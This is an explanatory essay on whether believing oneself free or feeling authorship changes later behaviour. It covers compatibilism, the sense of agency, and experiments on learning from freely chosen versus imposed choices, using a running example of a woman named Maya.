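# Does believing oneself free change later behaviour? Compatibilism and the function of the sense of agency

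## Free will, the sense of agency and what "believing oneself free" can mean

Free will is the power that people suppose they exercise when they choose one action over another and so become responsible for it. Philosophers have argued for over two thousand years about whether anyone has this power, and especially about whether anyone could have it if earlier events determine later ones. Most people believe that they choose freely, and most feel that they bring about their own actions. In the past two decades, psychologists have studied whether that belief and that feeling can alter later behaviour, whether they are right or wrong.

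Maya's friend turns up late on Tuesday and she snaps at him. A moment later she has the uncomfortable sense that *she* did that. On Friday he is late again, and she keeps her temper. The feeling may have marked the remark as hers, so that she learned something from his hurt look about her own conduct and not just about his thin skin. Or she may have learned this from the hurt look alone, and the feeling merely accompanied it. It is also possible that neither mattered much compared with Maya's general belief that people can control what they say if they want to.

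### Determinism, fatalism and Maya's Friday

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Fatalism is the thesis that what will happen will happen whatever one decides or tries. People often confuse the two, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes them by what guarantees the future. In fatalism, the guarantee comes from the will of the gods, their foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe, while in determinism it comes only from the way events unfold under natural law. Either thesis could be true without the other. A god might ordain a single death in a world where other events happen by chance, and a world might follow strict laws without anyone or anything having ordained what happens in it.

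Suppose that determinism is true, and that the state of the world a century ago allowed only one Friday, the one on which Maya keeps her temper. Her decision to keep quiet is still one of the events that led to that Friday, and her discomfort on Tuesday may be another. Had she shrugged off the quarrel, the world would have been different on Wednesday, and the same laws of nature might have led to a second outburst. Under fatalism, she would snap or keep quiet on Friday whatever she had felt and resolved. Determinism leaves open the possibility that her discomfort affected what she did, but doesn't guarantee it, since the feeling could be a by-product of the events that caused her behaviour. The ancient Lazy Argument concludes that effort is pointless if only one future is possible, but this conclusion requires fatalism and doesn't follow from determinism alone.

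In a looser sense of the word, determinism does make every future event "destined", given how things have gone so far. This usage is harmless as long as the word means no more than that. Maya's Friday would be destined in this sense and would still depend on what she thought about on Wednesday. Determinism also does not imply that anyone could have predicted her Friday, because in a world like ours no intelligence within the world could do the computation.

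Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, nobody can have free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two incompatibilist arguments premise by premise. The first starts from the premise that anyone who acts freely could have done otherwise. If determinism is true, only one future fits the actual past and the laws of nature, so nobody can do otherwise than they do, and therefore nobody acts freely. The second starts from the premise that anyone who acts freely is the ultimate source of the act. If determinism is true, conditions sufficient for every act were in place before the agent was born, so nobody is the ultimate source of anything they do, and therefore nobody acts freely.

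Compatibilists have attacked nearly every premise of the arguments that determinism rules out free will. Some argue that people in a deterministic world keep the ability to do otherwise, others that freedom never required it. Many deny that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its actions, but they have rarely claimed that a determined agent could be such a source. A free will sceptic, by contrast, holds that people lack the free will that would make them deserve blame or praise.

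### Feeling, opinion, confidence and capacity

"Maya believes herself free" could describe at least four different facts about her, and it is easy to mistake research on one for research on another.

The sense of agency is the experience, during or after a particular action, of controlling it and its effects. One leading theory is that the brain produces this experience by comparing the predicted and actual results of a movement. Belief in free will is a general opinion that people choose freely and are responsible for what they do. Feldman (2017), in *Making sense of agency*, stresses that this belief is fairly stable and covers other people as well as oneself: "I have free will" expresses the belief, whereas "I am exercising free will right now" describes something closer to the sense of agency. Self-efficacy is confidence that one can carry out a particular task or resolution, such as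 staying civil. Perceived control, a similar idea, is a person's estimate of how far outcomes depend on what they do. Self-efficacy and perceived control usually go together, but a student can be sure of writing a good essay and equally sure that the mark will depend on luck.

Finally, she may have the actual capacity to choose, meaning that she can weigh alternatives and settle on one. She can make a choice even if she cannot carry it out. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allison decides to walk her dog without knowing that a snowdrift is blocking her front door.

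The sense of agency does not always match a person's capacity for control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes patients with psychosis who, in rare cases, experience themselves as controlling events that they do not influence at all. Conversely, a clerk who carries out an order she could have refused may hardly feel that the act was hers, and Caspar and colleagues found that coercion weakened an indirect, time-based measure of the sense of agency.

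The sense of agency also does not depend on a general belief in free will. A philosopher can argue for years that nobody has free will and still feel that she is the one typing the argument. Some patients with damage to the medial frontal lobes have an anarchic hand, which reaches for nearby objects in movements the patient experiences as involuntary. Such a patient can still believe that people in general choose freely while having no sense of agency over the hand.

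Maya on Tuesday shows that someone can have a sense of agency without self-efficacy. She may fully feel that she was the one who snapped, yet have no confidence that she can stop herself next time. A good driver in a car that parks itself has self-efficacy without the sense of agency, because she is sure she could park the car but feels that she isn't the one parking it.

Belief in free will and self-efficacy are easier to confuse, because both sound like optimism about oneself. Feldman borrows a counterexample from Sappington, in which a person thinks she is incapable of some feat but still thinks she is free to choose whether to attempt it. Conversely, Feldman observes that many scientists show high self-control while regarding all actions as predetermined, and such a scientist could still be confident about finishing a grant application. Crescioni and colleagues found a moderate correlation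 of 0.35 between belief in free will and self-efficacy, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. Locus of control, a trait close to perceived control, is whether a person habitually credits outcomes to herself or to outside causes. The correlations Feldman collected between it and belief in free will range from roughly zero to 0.33.

A person can also believe in free will in general but lack the capacity to make a particular choice. The *Compatibilism* entry describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She did as she wanted, but the blond puppy was never an option for her, however firmly she may believe that people choose freely. Conversely, a philosopher who denies free will weighs up two dishes on a menu as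 competently as anyone else.

Confidence can mislead people in the same two ways. A smoker may be sure he could stop whenever he liked, then find that he can't. A drinker who could refuse a third drink may have concluded from past evenings that she can't. These cases matter for any claim that believing oneself free is good for people, because more confidence might make the drinker try to refuse but might also make the smoker put off getting help.

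### What people mean by free will

To study how the general belief in free will affects behaviour, psychologists have usually tried to weaken it by giving people a text or a set of statements against free will, then observed what they did. What such a text changes depends on what its readers think free will is. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) is the first systematic review of research on how people understand free will, covering 36 studies and 10,176 people. The recurring view is the fairly modest one that free will is the ability to choose in line with one's goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of other constraints.

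In the most direct studies, researchers asked people what they mean by free will. When Monroe and Malle had American undergraduates explain it in a few lines, 65% mentioned choice, 33% fulfilling one's desires and 29% the absence of internal or external constraints. Almost nobody needs to invoke an uncaused cause to say this. In a later interview study by the same pair, with only 39 people from the community, 81% said a being would need choice to have free will, and 28% said it would need a soul.

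The soul appears far more important to people when researchers bring it up themselves. Wisniewski and colleagues found that 77% of 900 people surveyed in the United States and 83% of 900 in Singapore agreed that free will requires an immaterial soul. Part of the gap may come from people agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes, since 86% of the Americans and 92% of the Singaporeans in the same survey endorsed both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist definition of free will. The soul also seems to matter to people mainly as a means, since Vonasch and colleagues found that crediting someone with a soul raised judgements of that person's free will almost entirely by making the person seem more capable of conscious decisions.

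Whether ordinary people seem to be compatibilists depends on how they are asked, as Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024) show in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of the experiments. Nichols and Knobe described a universe where everything, down to a man's decision to have French fries, had to happen given what came before. When they asked in the abstract whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86% of participants said no. But when they asked about an inhabitant who burns down his house with his wife and children inside, 72% held him fully responsible. A meta-analysis found that emotion had only a small effect on such answers, which counts against the obvious explanation, anger at the killer. Feltz and colleagues suspect that many of the apparent compatibilists would also ascribe free will to people in a fatalistic universe, in which case we can learn little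 from their answers about how they view determinism.

The abstract half of this pattern holds across several countries. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia the abstract question, and between 63% and 75% in each place gave the incompatibilist answer. Majorities in all four also thought that our universe is not deterministic, but in Wisniewski's survey 59% of Singaporean respondents endorsed determinism, compared with 31% of American respondents.

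It is uncertain how far any of this applies to people in general. Of the 33 studies in Lam and Yeung's review for which the participants' country is known, 29 used Americans, who were typically white and well educated. Berniūnas and colleagues argue that the meaning of "free will" also varies across languages. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026) reports that, among 8,917 people surveyed, stronger believers in free will were more punitive towards everyday wrongs. This may be evidence of a shared concept, but a scale can predict the same behaviour in many countries even if respondents understand free will differently.

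The scales themselves have a problem, even in English. Solum and Stephenson (2026), in *Measuring beliefs about free will*, examine the Free Will Inventory, a 29-item questionnaire whose designers took its vocabulary from philosophical debate. One item affirms that people have free will even when circumstances completely limit their choices. People with the ordinary concept of free will, on which constraint takes it away, should disagree, and would then be scored as weaker believers. Another item, "How people's lives unfold is completely up to them", is at least as much about perceived control as about choice. A rival scale, the Free Will and Determinism Plus, includes the statement that criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do, so a person's score partly reflects their attitude to crime. When an experiment reports a fall in "belief in free will", participants may therefore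 have changed their views about choice, control over their lives or blame. The fall need not come with greater belief in determinism, since the two beliefs are often uncorrelated in laypeople, a finding that recurs in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*.

### Useful, true, or a kind of freedom

Suppose Maya believes she could have kept quiet on Tuesday. Experiments can test whether this belief is useful by measuring whether people who believe such things about themselves learn faster from their lapses, try harder or treat others better, and how much needless guilt they feel. Those experiments cannot show whether the belief is true, because a false belief may help someone control their temper and a true one may have no effect.

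Philosophers can also disagree about whether being shaped by the belief amounts to freedom. Suppose Maya restrained herself on Friday partly because she saw herself as someone who can do better. A free will sceptic can accept this, and even recommend the belief, but still deny that she deserves credit for her restraint. A compatibilist may agree with the sceptic about every cause of that restraint and hold that a person who corrects herself in this way is acting freely.

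## How a judgement of authorship can change the next choice

Maya's discomfort on Tuesday came after the remark, so it cannot have caused the remark. It may still have helped to cause her restraint on Friday. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After an action, the mind judges whether it caused the outcome.
2. That judgement decides what the person learns from the outcome.
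3. What the person has learned steers later choices.
4. So the judgement causes later behaviour, even if it did not cause the action it is about.

Few people would dispute that past lessons influence later choices, so the argument depends mostly on premise 2, especially the word "decides". If Maya would have learned just as much from her friend's hurt look without the discomfort, the conclusion is false. To support the argument, an experimenter has to change only the judgement and find that people learn something different.

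The argument holds even if Maya's judgement is unconscious or mistaken. It also holds whether or not determinism is true and whether or not she believes in free will.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner gave a version of this argument while defending his better-known claim that conscious will is an illusion. On his account, the feeling of willing an action is an "authorship emotion", which marks the action as one's own, both at the time and in memory. It lets a person distinguish a light she switched on from one that flickered on by itself. The mere thought that an act was hers could do this too, but Wegner holds that a bodily feeling ties the act to her more firmly and makes it more memorable. She learns from many such actions what she can and cannot do, and comes to see herself as a good or bad person.

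Wegner compares the feeling of authorship to a ship's compass, which the pilot checks before deciding where to turn, although the needle does not turn the ship. The feeling can also mislead. In one of his examples, someone gives old cans to the poor just to clear out a cupboard. She happens to have had a compassionate thought beforehand, and she feels proud of her kindness. If she gives again next month because she now thinks of herself as generous, a mistaken feeling of authorship has changed what she does. But Wegner's evidence mostly concerns how the feeling arises and when it goes wrong, and it leaves open whether people learn differently from actions they feel they authored.

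### How people judge that they caused something

The comparator model is the best-known account of how the brain makes such judgements. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain sends a command to the arm and a copy of that command to an internal model of the arm, which predicts what the movement will look and feel like. The brain then compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. If they match, she experiences the movement as hers. If somebody jogs her elbow, they don't match, and she doesn't experience the movement as hers.

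Chris Frith proposed the model in 1992 to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements or thoughts. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), the mechanism's main function is to let people correct a movement before it goes wrong. The same signals could then also be used to work out who made the movement.

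Critics object that a perfect prediction leaves no difference between expected and actual sensations, and that it is unclear how a missing signal could produce a positive experience of control. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* reviews proposals that the sense of agency requires effort as well as successful prediction. On these proposals, a walker on unsteady rocks feels in control because she keeps correcting her steps and the corrections work. The original model also does not fit thinking and deciding. A person who predicts that she is about to think of Paris is already thinking of Paris, so there is no later event to compare with the prediction. The 2025 paper argues that a model based on gradually overcoming errors could cover thoughts as well as movements.

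People also work out afterwards what they must have done. On Wegner's theory, a person feels that she willed an action when she thought of it just beforehand, the thought matched the action and no other cause stood out. This inference can fail, as it did in nineteenth-century séances where groups sat with their hands on a table and waited for a spirit to move it. When the table moved, the sitters were convinced that they had not pushed it. The physicist Michael Faraday put force-measuring devices between their hands and the table, and found that their hands were moving it.

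Moore and Haggard found signs of both prediction and later inference in a single task. They measured intentional binding, a distortion in perceived time. A participant presses a key while watching a clock hand, and a tone follows a quarter of a second later. When asked where the hand was at each event, participants place the key press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the two seem closer together than they were. This does not happen when a machine moves the participant's finger. Moore and Haggard varied how often the tone followed the key press. When it usually did, participants judged the key press too late even on trials without a tone, so they must have been anticipating it. When it seldom did, they made this error only if a tone then sounded, so the tone must have altered their experience of the key press they had already made.

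It is less certain that binding measures the sense of agency at all. In *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, Kong (2026) points out that binding may reflect causality, predictability or attention rather than specifically whether an action was voluntary, and that its strength is often unrelated to how much control people say they felt. Kong also distinguishes authorship of a decision, a movement and an outcome. Maya may be certain that the remark was hers but unsure whether it caused the hurt look. Or she may decide to say nothing and feel that she made this decision, although she has made no movement and produced no outcome.

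So premise 1 is fairly safe, because people do make such judgements, and in more than one way. But "the judgement" may be several judgements that can disagree, and premise 2 holds only if one of them reaches the learning process.

### What the judgement does to learning

Many earlier events could have produced an outcome, and learning the right thing from it requires working out which of them did. This is the problem of credit assignment. A simple equation shows how a judgement of authorship could help solve it.

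Psychologists often model trial and error by supposing that a learner keeps a value, Q, for each option. After each outcome, r, the learner moves Q part of the way towards r. The gap between them, r − Q, is the prediction error, and the learning rate, α, sets how much of the gap the learner closes. To bring in authorship, we can multiply the change by p, the learner's judged probability that their own choice caused the outcome:

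Q ← Q + α·p·(r − Q)

If p is 1, this is the ordinary learning rule. If p is 0, the learner ignores the outcome.

Suppose that before Tuesday Maya gives snapping at her friend a value of 0.5 and keeping quiet a value of 0.4, so she snaps. He looks hurt, which counts as an outcome of 0, and her learning rate is 0.4. If she is fairly sure that her remark caused the look (p = 0.9), the value of snapping falls by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, to 0.32. That is below the value of keeping quiet, so on Friday she keeps quiet. If she thinks his bad day at work caused the look (p = 0.1), the value of snapping falls by only 0.02, to 0.48, and on Friday she snaps again. The two cases differ only in her judgement, which she made too late to affect Tuesday's remark.

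With these numbers, Maya changes her behaviour after one hurt look if p is above 0.5. If p is 0.1, she would need six hurt looks in a row before she changed it.

Whether the judgement helps her depends on its accuracy. If her remark caused the look and she blames his day at work, she goes on hurting him. If he was upset about work and she blames her remark, she concludes that it hurt him, which she had no reason to believe from what happened on Tuesday. The second mistake can also do harm. Suppose she has two routes to the office, with actual values of 0.5 and 0.4, and a freak accident delays her on the better one. If she blames the delay on her choice of route, she switches to the worse route and loses 0.1 per journey on average. She also stops gathering the evidence that would correct her, because that evidence comes from taking the better route.

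Kool and colleagues (2013) describe research on the illusion of control, in which people think a gamble is more likely to pay off if they chose it themselves, even though the odds are the same. The sitters at the séance made the opposite mistake, attributing to spirits what their own hands had done. A stronger tendency to see oneself as the author of events would have helped the sitters but harmed the gamblers.

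### Learning from free and imposed choices

To test whether authorship affects learning, researchers have compared choices that people make with choices made for them. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) recruited 80 people for a game in which they won or lost points by choosing Japanese characters (Brown University, 2014). The chance of winning ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the character. *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) describes how the design kept the comparison fair. In some trials, participants chose freely between two characters from a set of six. In others, they saw two characters from a second, visually distinct set and had to take the marked one. The experimenters copied each free choice into the second set, so every character had a counterpart that should have acquired the same value.

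When participants later had to pick the character more likely to win, they preferred the ones they had chosen freely to the matching characters imposed on them. They did this for all three characters that won more often than they lost, but not for the losing characters.

The equation doesn't quite predict this result. If free choice simply raised p, people would learn more from both losses and gains, and would have come to like the freely chosen losers less than the imposed ones. Cockburn and colleagues instead proposed that free choice strengthens learning only from unexpected rewards. On their model, one part of a midbrain structure called the substantia nigra detects when the brain has selected an action worth taking, and amplifies the dopamine signal that another part sends if a reward follows. The preference for chosen rewards is then a by-product of how the brain assigns credit.

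The researchers also looked at variants of a gene, DARPP-32, that affects how cells respond to dopamine in the striatum, an area involved in learning the value of actions. The preference for freely chosen characters was strongest for characters that won 80% of the time in people with one variant, and for characters that won 60% of the time in other people. This ties the preference to reward learning in the striatum. But Niv and colleagues observe that it cannot show how free choice boosts that learning, because the gene probably alters the balance between learning from good and bad results rather than the boost itself.

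Niv and colleagues suggest that people may prefer options they chose freely simply because they pay more attention when they have to earn points by choosing well than when they only have to follow a mark on the screen. They also considered whether random fluctuations could explain the preference, since an option that someone freely picks is likely to be one that happens to look good at that moment. But this should have produced the strongest preference among the low-value characters, where there was none.

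The result is odd if we think of authorship as a guide to learning, because a win reveals as much about an imposed character as about a chosen one. Participants therefore had every reason to give both outcomes full weight. If authorship did affect what they learned, it did so where it carried no useful information. That would be good evidence for premise 2, but it would also show that a true judgement of authorship can distort learning when it is irrelevant to what the person needs to learn, which here was whether the character had produced the win.

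Chambon and colleagues (2020) found a similar asymmetry in four experiments with about a hundred people in total. Participants gained or lost money by choosing between two options, and on some trials the experimenters dictated the choice. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (École normale supérieure, 2020) reports that participants gave good results more weight than bad ones after free choices but weighed the two equally after imposed choices.

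One experiment with 20 people varied whether they selected an option by pressing a button or by not pressing it. The asymmetry was the same in both cases, and Chambon and colleagues conclude that it depends on the decision rather than the movement. This is hard to explain with the comparator model in its usual form, because someone who chooses by keeping still sends no command to the muscles, so there are no predicted sensations to compare with real ones. Authorship of decisions, as Kong describes it, looks like a better explanation.

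The equation can accommodate the asymmetry if we suppose that people take more credit for successes than for failures. With Q at 0.5 and α at 0.4, a win that someone credits to herself at p = 0.9 adds 0.18 to the option's value, while a loss that she half attributes to bad luck, at p = 0.5, subtracts only 0.10. But this cannot fully explain the results. In some of these experiments participants also saw what the option they had rejected would have paid, and they gave more weight to bad news about it than to good, although they had not produced that outcome in any sense. Good news about the chosen option and bad news about the rejected one both suggest that the participant chose well.

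In Chambon and colleagues' computer simulations, learners with this bias outperformed others on the same tasks, both when rewards were common and when they were rare. Overvaluing a good option can help a learner stay with it through a run of bad luck. A biased judgement can therefore be useful in some environments, which slightly complicates the view that a judgement must be accurate to be beneficial. Simulated performance on two-option tasks does not, however, establish that the same bias helps people in ordinary life.

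The asymmetry may be smaller than it first appeared. People tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the results, and researchers can mistake this habit for learning more from good results. Palminteri (2022), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, addressed this with a model that includes both. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, show that the model is not enough. They simulated learners who tend to repeat their choices but learn equally from good and bad results, and the standard analysis still found a bias in nearly all of the ten experiments they examined. In simulations of one common task, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, but most of the ten experiments had a few hundred.

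After correcting for this, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found a significant bias in five of the ten experiments on one measure and in four on another. Of the four experiments by Chambon and colleagues, only the one that varied button presses showed a significant bias on both measures. The bias remained clear when they pooled all ten, so it seems to be real, but any single experiment is weak evidence for it. Part of the reported difference between free and imposed choices could also arise if people repeat their own choices more readily than imposed ones. Habit explains Cockburn's result less well, because it should have created some preference among the losing characters too, although participants would have chosen those less often.

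More recent studies have found related effects outside these gambling games. In *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks* (2024), participants sometimes chose between two tasks and sometimes were assigned one. In two of the experiments, a reward affected their next choice of task more if they had chosen the rewarded task themselves. Participants also returned to a task more often after choosing it than after being assigned it, and a stable preference for one of the tasks explained only part of this difference.

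### What else changes when someone else chooses

All of these comparisons face the same objection. When an experimenter takes over a choice, the participant may feel less like its author, but she also has less choice. Any difference in learning could come entirely from the lost choice, rather than from her judgement or feeling of authorship.

A person who chooses freely can test a hypothesis. If she suspects that the left-hand option has become the better one, she can try it. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* reports higher learning rates after free choices than after instructed ones, and raises the possibility that instructed choices seemed less informative. A surprising reward from an option she would not have chosen may look like a fluke. In *Autonomy in learning*, Zhang, van Lieshout and Bekkering (2026) ask whether choosing helps people learn because they value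 it or because it lets them predict what they will get. They report that the benefit of choice for memory varied with predictability.

People may also enjoy choosing. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, a standard learning model could explain how often people preferred to choose for themselves only after the researchers added a fixed bonus to every reward from a free action. This bonus raises r in the equation but does not change p. It could produce much the same pattern as Cockburn's, because it would apply to winning characters more often than to losing ones. Choice would then affect later behaviour by making rewards more pleasant, without any judgement about what caused them. Karsh and Eitam describe something similar on the smaller scale of a key press. People press faster and more often when the press has an immediate visible or audible effect,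 even if that effect is worth nothing to them.

An EEG study has ruled out one of these alternatives, the usefulness of the outcome, at least for an early stage of learning. In *My choice, my actions*, Schütz-Bosbach and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity while people learned from free choices and from two kinds of forced choice, one relevant to their later actions and one irrelevant, to separate the effect of an outcome's usefulness from the effect of having brought it about by choice. Self-determination increased the brain's monitoring of outcomes, but usefulness did not. Closer monitoring is a plausible first step towards learning more, though participants still had a real choice in one condition and none in the others.

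Animal research on controllability has been influential, but it has the same limitation. In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could stop by pressing a panel. A second group received the same shocks but could not stop them, and a third received none. Later they put each dog in a box where it could escape shock by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape, while those that had been able to stop them did about as well as the dogs that had received none. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. They reasoned that the second group had learned that nothing they did made any difference, and still acted on this lesson when it was no longer true. In terms of the equation, a low p was accurate in the first setting but became a harmful mistake in the next.

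In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory. Drawing on research into the brain circuits involved, most of it in rats, they concluded that passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged shock, driven by serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control. Circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this control and inhibit the brainstem response, and the experience protects the animal when it meets uncontrollable shocks later.

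On the revised theory, a dog that gives up does not necessarily believe that its efforts are useless. Detecting control still changes what an animal does later, which is what the argument needs. But the matched-shock experiments equalised only the shocks. One group had control and the other did not, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone how an animal would behave if it had control but failed to notice it, or perceived control that it did not have.

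### Changing the judgement and leaving the choice alone

A better test lets everybody choose freely and varies what they believe about the causes of the results. *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two such experiments, with 80 and 255 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants imagined mining for gold. They chose repeatedly between a yellow mine and a green one, and received either gold or plain rocks. They knew that a hidden agent might interfere. The agent could cause bad outcomes in some conditions and good outcomes in others.

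The researchers reasoned that someone who finds rocks in a mine learns little about the mine if a thief may have been there first. She should therefore learn less from bad results than from good ones when a hostile agent may have interfered, and less from good results than from bad ones when a helpful agent may have. Both patterns appeared in the same task. Having a choice can't easily explain this, since participants always had one. Enjoying choice can't easily explain it either, since that effect would not reverse with the agent's character. People therefore do not always learn more from success, and part of the bias in other experiments may come from what people assume caused their failures.

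Of the learning experiments described here, these two support premise 2 most directly, but they support it for a judgement about what caused an outcome, not for Wegner's feeling of authorship. A participant who blamed the thief for the rocks could still feel sure that she had chosen the green mine herself. To test the feeling, researchers would need to make the action feel more or less like the participant's own, while keeping the choice, the result and her beliefs about hidden causes the same, and then observe her next choice.

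*The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning* suggests that even a clear judgement of authorship does not always affect learning. Children, adolescents and adults played a similar game, in which they knew what kind of interference was possible but never saw whether it had happened. The children attributed outcomes to the hidden agent more often than the older participants did, yet they made less use of these attributions when learning which option was better. They may have been less confident in their attributions and so ignored them. Whatever the reason, the evidence does not support the word "decides" in premise 2. A judgement of authorship can affect what someone learns, and in adults it often seems to.

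It would also help to study the reverse of an imposed choice, in which people feel they have chosen although they had no real alternative. Niv and colleagues end their commentary by advising anyone who wants a child to be happy with a toy to have the child pick it "freely", even if only one option is viable. They say they have seen this work, but that is only an anecdote. Blind-choice experiments, in which people believe they have made a choice they never made, test the same idea under controlled conditions.

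## Guilt, regret and the thought that one could have done otherwise

In Dorfman and colleagues' experiments, people mining for imaginary gold learned differently depending on what they thought had caused a result, but nothing they did could hurt anyone. Maya has hurt a friend, and her discomfort on Tuesday includes guilt, which is painful and comes with the thought that she could have kept quiet. The pain and the thought might each help her do better on Friday. But the thought looks doubtful if determinism is true, because then only one course of events was possible on Tuesday.

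### Emotion as feedback

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* that emotions work mainly as feedback on what has already happened, rather than as direct causes of behaviour. They distinguish conscious emotion, which builds and fades slowly and usually involves bodily arousal, from automatic affect, a quick twinge of liking or disliking that a person may not even notice. Someone who meets a tiger has to run before she has had time to become properly afraid. On their account, the twinge sets her running, perhaps within a tenth of a second, and the fear develops while she runs. The arousal may help her run faster, but the main benefit of the fear comes later. She now associates the meadow where she met the tiger with the tiger itself, and the next time she thinks of walking that way, a twinge of unease makes her turn back.

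Maya's guilt could work in the same way. It makes her go over what she said, and on Friday she may feel a twinge as a similar remark comes to mind. Baumeister and colleagues also describe a route that depends on foresight. People learn which emotions their actions tend to bring and choose actions that bring the emotions they prefer. Maya might keep quiet on Friday to avoid another evening like Tuesday's, in which case guilt would affect her behaviour even though she doesn't feel any that day.

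Baumeister and colleagues support this theory with a review of other researchers' findings and an evolutionary argument that natural selection would probably have removed emotions if they mainly caused rash behaviour. The evolutionary argument is stronger against direct causation than for feedback, since feedback can also do harm, for instance by keeping someone awake over a remark she made years ago. The theory doesn't require any thought about alternatives. The woman who met the tiger will avoid the meadow whether or not she thinks she could have stayed at home. If the thought that one could have done otherwise affects learning, it must add something to this basic mechanism.

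### What regret adds

Frith and Metzinger, in *What's the Use of Consciousness?*, argue that it does. Chris Frith is the psychologist who proposed the comparator model, and Thomas Metzinger is a philosopher. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The experience of agency seems to come too late to cause the action it accompanies.
2. This experience has two parts: the sense that I am doing this, and the sense that I could have done something else.
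3. Regret needs both parts, because to regret a choice is to think that I would have done better if I had chosen differently.
4. People foresee regret and choose so as to avoid it.
5. So the experience of agency affects later choices, by way of regret.

If premise 1 is false and the experience does come in time, it influences behaviour more than the argument needs, so critics of the conclusion will do better to attack the other premises. Premise 4 has experimental support. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2007) ran auctions in which the highest bidder won and paid her bid. Some bidders knew that they would learn the winning bid if they lost, and so might discover that they could have won at a price they would gladly have paid. They bid significantly more than bidders who expected to learn nothing. Because the groups differed in the information they expected afterwards, the prospect of regret is a good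 explanation of the higher bids.

The auctions do not show that regret has to be conscious to have this effect. Frith and Metzinger themselves describe a study by Logan and Crump that should make us cautious. Skilled typists slowed down after making a mistake, but not after the experimenters inserted one on the screen. When asked, the typists could not tell the two kinds of mistake apart. Some part of the typing process registered which mistakes were the typists' own and adjusted to them, without any experience of authorship that the typists could report.

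Frith and Metzinger accept that much control is unconscious in this way, but they think conscious regret matters at a higher level, where a person's own wishes conflict with what her group expects of her. A group that discovers a wrongdoer punishes her and thinks less of her. They suggest that a person who feels regret does both to herself, even if nobody else has found out. This would explain why regret is especially intense when a choice has broken a social norm. It might also explain why people take their own agency for granted. Adults reward and punish children as if the children controlled what they do, so children learn to expect to be held responsible too early to remember learning it.

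This is an attractive account of what regret is for, but most of it is a hypothesis about how human societies evolved. Frith and Metzinger acknowledge that research on the effects of regret is at an early stage, and some of the effects they list are unhelpful: brooding, anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

### Two readings of "could have done otherwise"

When Maya thinks "I could have kept quiet", she might mean either of two things:

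- *Same past, different act.* With everything exactly as it was up to the moment she spoke, she might still have kept quiet.
- *Different weighing, different act.* She would have kept quiet if she had weighed things differently.

If determinism is true, no one could have done otherwise given exactly the same past. It can still be true that a person would have done otherwise if they had weighed their reasons differently, because this claim is about what would have followed from a slightly different past.

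Suppose that Maya decides whether to snap at her friend by comparing two numbers. The relief of snapping is worth 5 to her. Her friend's hurt feelings would count for 8 if she gave them full weight, but on Tuesday she is tired and gives them half weight, so they count for only 4 and she snaps. Chance plays no part in this, so if we repeated Tuesday with the same weights, she would snap every time.

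That evening she thinks the quarrel through and realises that she hardly considered how he would feel. She sees that if she had given his feelings three-quarters of their full weight, they would have counted for 6 and she would have kept quiet. This is true even though the process that led her to speak was deterministic, and she learns from it what to change. If she gives his feelings that much weight on Friday, she will keep quiet, partly because of the regret she felt on Tuesday.

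Now suppose that Maya's decisions involve real chance, and that with the weights exactly as they were on Tuesday she would snap seven times in ten. The same-past reading is now true, because with the same past she might have kept quiet. But this doesn't show her how to snap less often. Whatever she can adjust, such as her attention, her mood or how much she cares about her friend, was the same in the replays where she snapped and in those where she didn't, so she still has to change the weights. A believer in a stronger kind of freedom may object that choosing is not a matter of chance, and that on Tuesday Maya had a power to resist which she failed to use. The lesson would then be to use it next time. But if she resolves to do that, she will make Friday's choice from a different past, one that includes the resolution.

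So the different-weighing reading is enough to learn from, provided that experience can bring about the change in weighing. Danielle, who cannot want to touch a blond-haired dog, would have picked the blond puppy if she had wanted to. That conditional is true but useless to her, because regret will not make her want to. Philosophers use such cases to argue that this kind of conditional does not capture what it is to be able to do something. The narrower lesson for learning is that Maya should look for the nearest change she could actually have made, such as pausing before she spoke.

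An incompatibilist can accept all this and reply that it fits regret over a bad chess move better than guilt. On this view, to feel guilty is to feel that one deserves blame, and nobody deserves blame for an act she could not have avoided, given everything as it was. If determinism is true, Maya could not have avoided what she did, so her feeling that she deserves blame is mistaken, even if it improves her conduct.

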